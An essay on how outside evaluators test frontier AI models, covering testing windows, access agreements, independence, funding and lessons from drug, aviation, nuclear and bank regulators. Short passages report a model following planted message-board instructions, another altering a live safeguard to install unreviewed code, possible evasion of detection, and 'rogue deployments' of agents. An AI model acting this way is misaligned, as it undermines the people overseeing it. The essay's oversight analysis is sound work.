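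Testing each of Google's four models for 20 working days would take 80 days, but seven weeks contain only 35, so an evaluator would have to run an average of 2.3 tests at once. If Anthropic and OpenAI released models at the same rate, the evaluator would be running nearly seven. With five people per test, it would need about 34 people for a single area of risk, roughly the whole staff of the American centre. They would also have little time left to write harder tasks for the next generation of models.

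Smaller models don't always need every test. OpenAI skipped its tests for the most severe biological abilities on GPT-6 Luna, its fastest and cheapest new model, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for the next level down. An outside evaluator could adopt a similar rule and save its time for models that advance the frontier. It would have to be careful with decisions about autonomy, since a less capable model may also be worse at staying within its instructions. In one OpenAI test, GPT-6 Sol carried out unauthorised instructions from a planted message board in 11% of samples, while the more capable Astra never did.

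### Use inside the company

Developers use new models internally before release. OpenAI now requires Astra-based models to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before they become widely available to staff as coding agents. Monitors watch the models' work and can alert a person to stop it. OpenAI designs the tests and decides whether a model has passed. Its account of the process mentions no role for outside evaluators.

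The company also has better evidence about internal use than an outsider could easily get. It simulated Astra's responses to 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff. The monitor flagged 34 responses as ones a reasonable user would strongly object to, less than half the number for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, Astra altered a safeguard on a live system so that it could install unreviewed code.

The rate is low, about one in 1,600, but a company that gave its agents 10,000 such tasks a day could expect about six serious flags daily, or nearly 90 in two weeks. An evaluator who first saw the model shortly before its public release would have missed all of them.

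In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work on making AI more capable). The company calls the delay an experiment.

It isn't clear whether outside evaluators have a role during the 14-day wait. If they got access on the first day, they would have ten working days, which is more than AISI or CAISI had with Opus 4.6 and half of what the EU code recommends. The timing would also be much better, since their findings could affect the model's first use in research. If they don't get access during the wait, only Anthropic's own staff gain time. The effect would also depend on whether a bad result could extend the wait, and on who could decide that. Other internal uses, such as ordinary software work, could carry their own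 risks during the wait.

### Whether longer windows are worth the delay

Developers have a reasonable case against longer testing periods. Google released a model about every 12 days in the autumn, so it would release two more while a rival did four extra weeks of testing. A company that waited alone would be the only one to lose ground. This objection is much weaker if every developer has to wait equally long, though companies in countries without the rule would still gain an advantage.

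OpenAI also argues in its GPT-5.6 card that broad access makes people safer. Its tests suggested that the model was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, which gives defenders a chance to repair their systems before attackers improve. Delaying release would leave them less time to do so. The argument is plausible for GPT-5.6 but weaker for GPT-6 Astra, which built working attacks against well-protected software.

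OpenAI also says it learns from real use and fixes jailbreaks as people report them. A staged release can combine this with more testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that, at the US government's request, the company first gave the model to a small group of trusted partners. It published the full card 13 days later. A delay like this is more useful for finding holes in a filter, which the company can repair overnight, than for testing an agent with access to live systems, which could do damage that a later repair won't undo, such as deleting a database.

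Continuous access during training would remove much of the delay. METR wrote in its report on GPT-5 that developers should ideally run such evaluations before or during training and adapt them to their training plans. AISI's continuing collaboration with Anthropic already works partly this way. AISI published early results from its sabotage tests in November 2025, expanded the suite, and then ran it on pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

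In the 30-day schedule, a team with earlier access could finish the connection work and trial runs before the final checkpoint existed, saving six days. If it also did half its transcript reading on earlier checkpoints, it would save another five days and need about 19 with the final one. It would also see abilities such as Astra's control over its reasoning develop, and could start writing harder tasks months earlier.

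Evaluators with early access to a model would still have to test its safeguards late, because developers often finish them last. Early access to GPT-5.5's weights would not have helped AISI verify a configuration that OpenAI was still changing. A developer could give evaluators time to test the final safeguards by freezing them a week before release, except for fixes that the evaluator then checks.

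Evaluators cannot answer some questions just by spending more time with a model. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. If a later model appeared much better behaved, it might have either improved or learned to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to tell which through traditional pre-deployment testing, however long it lasts, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

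## Access that depends on developers and governments

Neither METR nor Britain's AISI had a legal right to the access that developers gave them. By October 2026, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices, where they could study internal systems that outsiders rarely see. A few weeks earlier, AISI had lost early access to new American models because the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold them.

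### What an evaluator may need to see

An evaluator can learn a lot about a model's abilities through the same kind of interface that customers use. But measuring a dangerous ability fully usually also requires a version of the model with weaker safeguards, because a refusal to write an attack doesn't show whether the model could write one.

The full chain of thought helps explain why a model did something. An agent that doesn't delete a customer database may have concluded that deleting it was wrong, or it may have suspected that it was being tested. Customers often see only a summary, which could leave out the suspicion.

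With the weights, an evaluator could retrain the model or examine its internal calculations. Training information would show which behaviour the developer rewarded. Records of internal use show how often a model misbehaves in real work. Interviews help an evaluator decide which records to request and how far to trust them.

| Type of access | METR | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office, by law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
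| Model through an interface | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can require it |
| Version with fewer refusals | For some models | For some models | Not stated | Not named in the AI Act |
| Full chain of thought | At four developers | Not stated | Not stated | Not named in the AI Act |
| Weights of closed models | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it | The Act names source code, not weights |
| Training information | At Anthropic | "Privileged access", extent not stated | Not stated | Can require it |
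| Internal use | At four developers | Not stated | Not stated | Can ask about it |
| Staff interviews | About 15 at Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated | Can put written questions |

The government institutes publish much less about their agreements than METR does, so they may have more access than the table shows. Apollo Research and SecureBio usually get one or two checkpoints for a few days.

### What developers ask for in return

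Developers expect secrecy about unreleased models. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer they are working with and when, and they refer to the model by a codename. These rules protect the developer but limit how many colleagues can check the work.

Holding other companies' secrets also makes an evaluator a target for attackers. METR's *Updates* report that in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and that somebody later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes that no sensitive information got out. A breach would do more damage now that its staff work inside a developer.

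Developers also want some control over what an evaluator publishes. The terms of METR's recent work have varied a good deal:

| METR's work | What METR saw | The developer's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Internal models with full reasoning, and information about internal use and monitoring, at four developers | Could withhold its own non-public information or quit unannounced, but couldn't block the report |
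| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | The internal version of the report | Could redact or veto the review |
| Assessment of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, but METR could say that it had |

Anthropic didn't use its veto. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic asked for no redactions and that METR made only minor edits in response to its comments. But if a company can veto a bad review without anyone knowing, a run of good published reviews is weak evidence that the company is safe.

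Participants' right to quit unannounced raises the same problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants. If a fifth company with worse monitoring had joined and then left, the industry would have looked safer than it was, and METR could not have told anyone about the withdrawal. METR concluded that the four participants' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made these deployments hard to shut down.

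### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the best public example of deep access. Dario Amodei had promised in September to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, comparing them to supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would see the unpublished information and publish reasoned conclusions.

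METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic also provided equipment and workspace.

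Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw. The list included measurements from pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and from reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. METR also saw the computing power used for each, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

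METR's main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. The index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other ways of doing the analysis gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would make the later growth look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

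Based on everything it saw, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by themselves, although researchers reported "signs of life".

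Readers can check only part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the confidential details it removed might help its competitors move faster.

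That is a legitimate reason for the redactions, because a rival that learned which methods had worked could copy them, and this might speed up the progress that METR was worried about. But the redactions also prevent the public from determining whether the speed-up has reached a factor of two, which is the most important question in the assessment.

### The August risk report

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. The published confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, extends well below and above two.

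The public version of Anthropic's August report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR could read. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

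METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence fairly reported its best guess but was misleading about how sure the company was. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in these estimates. A reader would have thought the threshold was some way off, while the company privately considered it plausible that it had passed the threshold.

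Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR published, the company said it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

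### Candour and dependence

Nobody outside Anthropic could have made this criticism without seeing the private report, and Anthropic allowed METR to publish the criticism. Anthropic also had reason to expect it. In May, METR (2026) had written that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, citing, among other problems, a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Three months later METR got much deeper access, so the public criticism evidently hadn't ended the relationship.

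In a note to its Frontier Risk Report, METR writes that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that this affected its judgement. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is often good editing. But an evaluator with a legal right to future access would have less reason to consider a company's feelings when deciding what to leave out.

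Anthropic also narrowed the assessment midway. Bot Mutiny reports that the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR could disclose the change but not reverse it. It also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed that person's work.

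The harshest critic, the newsletter writer Gyges (2026), argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it lacks independence, staff and authority. By METR's own account, some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. It also works from a research centre that hosts some of the companies' staff. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

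Gyges published this in September, before the assessment came out. The objection about authority has held up best, since Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR's criticism of the August report counts against the idea that METR is too close to Anthropic to embarrass the company. Staffing is a limit, but it is inexpensive to fix. Two and a half people for 11 weeks is about half a person-year, or roughly $185,000 at IFP's rate. Almost any government could afford many times that amount, but it couldn't have bought the access.

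A deeper objection is that only a chosen few can examine the evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. The science of loss-of-control risk is young, companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify, and good performance on an alignment benchmark may only show that the model learned to game it in training. An auditor in this field is therefore doing research, and other researchers need the data to find the auditor's mistakes. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Another outsider couldn't repeat METR's work without a similar invitation.

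A regulator could read the full evidence without publishing it, which would protect trade secrets. Mowshowitz wants Congress to go further and subpoena Anthropic for the complete report. Either step would remove the developer's control over who sees the evidence, but only publication would fully answer Cotra's objection.

Independent evaluators also don't always verify developers' fixes. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected the live system, but METR hasn't verified this. Similarly, AISI never got to verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

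### Seventeen days without new models

AISI's trouble began in September, before newspapers reported it, when Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI the model. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. President Trump met the British prime minister at the United Nations the same day.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official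 confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies declined to comment.

The official's explanation is hard to reconcile with events a few weeks earlier, when AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. American agencies may have finished with Astra quickly enough for AISI to test it as well. Otherwise, the policy was newer than the official implied.

AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, as its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged, but this looks more like Anthropic going along with the US government than refusing by its own choice. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was working with the government to extend access to international partners. Some coverage suggested that the choice was Anthropic's. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had "declined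 to submit a model" for the second time in a month. The second case is less certain, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had confirmed withholding the models released on 22 September when Kelly wrote.

AISI couldn't compel Anthropic or the White House to allow access, so it made little difference whether Anthropic was willing. The White House wanted to keep Opus 5.5 from a close ally's government, but METR, an American nonprofit, could apparently still test it. METR completed a pre-deployment evaluation and published a summary on the day of the model's release.

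The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The companies could again share models with AISI before release without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal did not require any company to do so.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The real gap was probably longer, because AISI had missed Mythos 5.1 before the first report. Even 17 days is longer than any stated testing window for the 2026 models compared earlier, so an interruption like this can easily prevent an entire pre-deployment test. This one did less damage than it might have because AISI's riskiest cyber tests were already on hold until 1 October.

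A British law requiring companies to share their models wouldn't guarantee evaluators access. Britain could make early access a condition of selling a model in the country, but the US government could still forbid American companies from sending unreleased models abroad. A company in that position would have to break one government's rules or delay its British launch. Bloomberg reported that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

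### The American centre loses its public voice

The American institute's access to models doesn't depend on a foreign government, but the institute has been losing control of what it can tell the public. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI, as the institute was then called. Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the White House on 26 June, citing reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, and asked that it be allowed to continue.

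According to the letter, the executive order instructs the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Those agencies set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The public may therefore learn less about these models even as the government learns more.

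There are good reasons not to publish some results, such as working instructions for a new attack. Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's role but argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and shows buyers the weaknesses of Chinese models.

CAISI still published some work. veda.ng lists a July assessment of GLM-5.2, another model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and CAISI's joint work with AISI on Kimi K3 appeared the same month. Both fit an order that mainly concerned American models. But CAISI's 2026 list shows no assessments of American models before June either, so it's hard to tell from the published record how much the order changed.

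The Associated Press reported in November that the centre's staff answer informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who knew about the continuing conversations. The officials spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that politics will now influence the findings, or that officials will soften them to please the technology industry. Others told the agency that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, ABC News reports. Both could happen. The centre is tiny, has no permanent director and depends on a $10 million budget, so a powerful patron would be useful to it and very hard for its staff to contradict.

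The problem is worse because the arrangement is informal. With a formal reporting line, Congress would at least know which office could change a finding and whom to question if one disappeared.

AISI is more outspoken, but it is part of a government department, so it can be independent of the companies and still depend on ministers for permission to speak. Its November letter warning about the limits of current safety methods was published at the prime minister's request. A later prime minister might prefer to keep such a letter private.

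### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU AI Office is the only evaluator discussed here that can demand access by law. Its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and they come from a few articles of the AI Act:

- Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over the technical documentation that the Act obliges it to keep, and any further information needed to check compliance.
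- Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model if that information isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, "including source code", and can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.
- Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
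- Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access for an evaluation is one of the grounds.

A company with €20 billion in yearly sales would risk a fine of up to €600 million for refusing to give the Office access, whereas AISI can only complain publicly if a company refuses.

The Office began using the first of these powers on 24 August, when it sent requests for information. Veda.ng's survey, written that month, found that no institute had imposed a fine or forced the delay of a Western frontier model. This was to be expected, since the powers had taken effect only weeks earlier and a careful investigation takes much longer.

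Even full use of these powers would leave gaps in oversight of how much autonomy developers give their models. Providers don't need the Office's approval before releasing a model, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If a developer let a new model work unsupervised on its own training code for three days, the Commission would probably have trouble intervening until the company offered the model to customers in Europe.

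The Office's staffing is another constraint. According to veda.ng, it had more than 125 people in six units in mid-August and was recruiting about 40 contract staff for enforcement. If it fills all 40 posts, it will exceed the roughly 140 staff the Commission planned in 2024. But if they were split evenly, each unit would have fewer than 30 people, and only some of them could run a test. The Office probably has enough people to send requests and read the answers, but it would struggle to evaluate several developers' models thoroughly at the same time.

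METR has a contract to advise the EU AI Office on methods for assessing loss-of-control risks. The Commission's power to appoint experts could give METR's staff legal authority to enter a company, which would solve their greatest problem, access. But a company that had received them as the Commission's inspectors might be less willing to invite them back voluntarily, and more careful about what it showed them if it did.

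### Who pays

METR, an American nonprofit, says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from frontier developers' employees. Its funding comes mainly from foundations and individuals. The British government also supports it through AISI, although METR sometimes gets better access than AISI does. In August METR announced commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months, seven times the American centre's yearly budget, though the money may have to cover several years.

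METR uses large numbers of free tokens from the developers, for engineering and general research as well as for evaluations. If a company withdrew them, METR's costs would rise, but it could probably afford to buy the tokens it uses for testing. At the prices assumed earlier, the day-long suite takes $100,000 worth of tokens per model, so testing ten models a year would cost $1 million. However, METR couldn't buy access to an unreleased model.

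Company resources play a bigger part in Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), citing the Cabinet Office, reports that OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support, and neither contribution is a cash grant. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British biotechnology company, will also collaborate with the lab.

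The government is putting £100 million into the lab. If the two developers' contributions are taken at face value, they could therefore supply two-thirds of its resources. That may suit work on detecting outbreaks or designing vaccines, where the lab mainly needs the best models it can get, but it would be a poor basis for judging whether those models are safe to release. Anthropic lists independence among the qualities an evaluator needs, and says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A lab that relied on Anthropic's credits and engineers would struggle to meet that standard when testing Claude.

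The government could avoid the conflict by keeping the lab's research separate from safety testing and having AISI buy the tokens for its own tests. Running the day-long suite on ten models a year would cost a little over 1% of AISI's budget.

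## How other regulators manage with fewer experts than the industry

Older regulators also rely on the companies they oversee for information, expertise and often money, and all of them are much smaller than those companies. Merck, one of many drug companies, spent about $18 billion on research and development in 2024. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether Merck may sell a new medicine, has $2.5 billion a year for all its work on human drugs, according to its latest budget request, *Fiscal Year 2027*.

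| Regulator | Yearly budget | Share from industry fees | Staff | Staff of one company it oversees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, human drugs programme, fiscal 2026 | $2.5bn | 73% | 6,929 | Merck, about 75,000 |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), aviation safety, fiscal 2024 | About $1.7bn | Almost none | More than 7,000, of whom roughly 1,300 certify aircraft | Boeing, about 170,000 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), fiscal 2026 | $971.5m | 84% | About 2,800 | Constellation Energy, about 14,000 |
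| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bank supervisor, 2023 | About $1.2bn | Nearly all | About 3,500 | JPMorgan Chase, about 310,000 |

JPMorgan Chase has about 90 employees for each one at the OCC, which also oversees around a thousand other banks. OpenAI outnumbers Britain's AISI, which has about 200 staff, by a smaller ratio. The comparison makes AISI's position look better than it is, because most bank employees do work that an examiner can easily follow, while many OpenAI employees build the models. Still, a regulator doesn't have to match the firm it regulates if it can find a way to compensate, and these agencies have found different ways.

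### Drugs: the company has to prove its case

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to show that the drug is safe and that it works. The company pays for the laboratory research and the trials, which usually take years, and submits the results. FDA staff check the data, inspect factories and decide whether to approve the drug. The burden of proof is on the company, so the drug stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive.

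This saves the regulator a lot of work. FDA staff spend an average of 7,849 hours reviewing an application for a novel drug, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. That is less than four years of one person's work, or about $890,000 at the agency's average cost per employee, which happens to match the cost given earlier for running the day-long suite of AI tests on the first model. AISI's yearly budget would cover about 100 drug reviews, but it might not cover the trials behind even one of them.

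Reviewing original applications is only a small part of FDA's work, though. At its average hours per review, the 157 it received in fiscal 2025 would occupy about 400 people, while the whole prescription drug programme pays for roughly 7,400. The rest handle trials that haven't yet led to an application, changes to existing drugs, meetings with companies, side effects that appear after approval, and administration. A licensing body that budgeted only for its licensing decisions would be far too small.

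Companies pay for most of this through user fees, which Congress introduced in 1992 because reviews were slow. In return, FDA promises to act on 90% of applications by a deadline. For a novel drug the deadline is ten months, or six for a priority case, counted from the end of a 60-day check that the application is complete. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) credits the fees with cutting review times from an average of over 29 months in 1992 to a median of 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. The Chamber is a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the fees, and comparing an average with a median may exaggerate the improvement, though it was still very large.

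FDA's human drugs programme shrank from 8,057 staff in fiscal 2025 to an estimated 6,929 in fiscal 2026, a fall of 14%. The agency still met nearly all its deadlines for novel products in 2025, according to *It's About Time* (Silverman and Pham, 2026).

Fees didn't prevent the loss of staff. The programme's budgeted fee income rose by $109 million between the two years, but it paid for 885 fewer people. The FDA ended fiscal 2025 with $414 million in unspent prescription drug fees. More than 1,000 jobs across the agency were still open in November (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*), and the Senate hadn't yet confirmed a new commissioner. An AI regulator with guaranteed fees could also end up short of staff if the government stopped it from hiring.

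Deadlines put some pressure on reviewers to approve drugs. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though FDA disputed the analysis. But drugs aren't approved automatically when FDA misses a deadline, and the agency routinely turns companies down. About a quarter of the priority applications and a third of the standard applications it received in fiscal 2024 did not win approval in the first round.

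The fees also give the industry some influence. Every five years, FDA consults drug companies, along with patients and doctors, on the performance goals. *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) shows that the current fees for brand-name drugs, generics and biosimilars (close copies of biological drugs) all expire on 30 September 2027. If the fees lapsed, FDA would lose most of its human drugs budget. The law partly protects the public share by requiring the fees to add to the money Congress provides rather than replace it.

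Politicians can also influence which products a regulator reviews first. Under a pilot programme, FDA offered vouchers for a decision within months to companies that agreed to lower prices, manufacture in the United States or address an unmet health need. Eighteen products received vouchers in 2025. The agency appears to have since paused the programme, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026). A government that wanted favours from an AI developer could likewise offer it a faster review.

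The drug system closes four of the five gaps fairly well. Fees bring in money, the company supplies the laboratories, the review clock doesn't run while an application is incomplete, and a company that withholds data gets no approval. The expertise gap remains because the FDA still needs people who can tell a good trial from a bad one.

### Aviation: the manufacturer's staff do some of the regulator's work

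The FAA deals with its shortage of engineers by relying on those who work for manufacturers. Good Morning America reported that manufacturers such as Boeing do part of the certification of their own aircraft under a programme that Congress mandated. Selected Boeing employees approve designs on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing pays them and manages their careers. The FAA chooses which approvals to delegate and can keep the difficult ones.

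The arrangement failed with the 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of a 1967 airliner. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. A single faulty sensor could trigger it. MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

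The FAA then asked an international panel of aviation authorities to review the certification, which led to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Its main finding, quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*, was that with adequate FAA oversight "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety". But in this case, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

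According to Insurance Journal (2019), the panel found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the project. It also found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some employees who held FAA authority. DW reported that Boeing altered MCAS during certification and communicated key changes poorly. AI evaluators have the same problem when they test a checkpoint that differs from the released model.

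Congressional investigators were harsher. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, described "grossly insufficient oversight" and regulatory capture, meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to supervise. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) noted that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing".

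The two accounts differ in emphasis, and both groups had biases. The panel consisted largely of regulators, many of whom delegate work themselves, and the committee's report came from one party's staff. Their findings are still broadly compatible. Too few specialists understood the software, and when the FAA's experts objected, their managers could side with Boeing. Hiring more specialists would have fixed the shortage, but managers could still have overruled them.

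Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe," said Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman. A regulator therefore needs enough expertise to notice when its rules have missed something.

Delegation closes much of the gap in staff, time and facilities, and it gives the regulator's work to people with full access. But the expertise stays with the company, so the FAA can rely on it safely only if some of its own staff know enough to question the company's answers. Congress kept the system after the crashes, but in December 2020 it gave the FAA a say in which company employees could act on its behalf and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

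AI developers already test their own models and write their own system cards. This resembles delegation, except that no regulator chose the testers or the tests, and none can take the work back.

### Nuclear power: inspectors who stay at the plant

The NRC stations at least two inspectors at each American nuclear power plant. They live nearby, walk around the site without an escort, attend meetings and read maintenance records. The NRC pays them and moves them on after some years so that they don't become too close to the plant's staff. They see the plant on ordinary days, which a visiting team rarely does.

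The nuclear industry pays most of the NRC's costs. The law requires the agency to recover about 100% of its budget through fees, apart from certain excluded activities, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The NRC puts that amount at about $819.4 million for fiscal 2026. Plant owners pay an annual fee whatever the agency decides about them. They and new applicants also pay $337 for each hour that staff spend on their cases, or $154 for certain work on advanced reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*.

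Because the NRC bills by the hour, applicants pay for the extra review that a complicated application needs. In June 2026 the NRC put fixed caps on many of its fees to make costs more predictable for companies. Once a review reaches its cap, the applicant presumably stops paying, and the agency has to find the money for any further questions elsewhere.

On-site inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) didn't prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2001, NRC staff suspected that reactors of its type had dangerous cracks in the lid of the reactor vessel, and they drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let it run until mid-February 2002. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a lining less than half an inch thick to hold back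 the reactor's high-pressure water.

The NRC's resident inspectors had seen warning signs, such as filters that kept clogging with rust, but nobody connected them with the lid. The agency had the legal power to close the site, but its inspector general concluded that it delayed largely to spare the owner financial losses.

Resident inspectors close the gaps in access and time because they are already on site when something happens and don't need an invitation. Fees close the funding gap. Expertise remains a problem, since an inspector may see a clue without knowing what it means. A lack of facilities matters less because the inspectors mostly check the owner's tests and equipment.

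### Banks: examiners who saw the problem

Bank supervisors have the strongest position. At the largest banks, examiners work on site all year, read internal reports and question managers. Since 1989 Congress has let the main federal bank regulators pay staff outside the ordinary civil-service scale, so senior examiners can earn more than its maximum. Fees on banks fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, so it doesn't depend on Congress for a yearly budget. Examiners can also order a bank to fix a weakness while it stays open.

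Silicon Valley Bank, which served California technology companies, failed in March 2023 even though its Federal Reserve supervisors had found many of its weaknesses. It had 31 open warnings about its safety and soundness, three times the average for similar banks, according to regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

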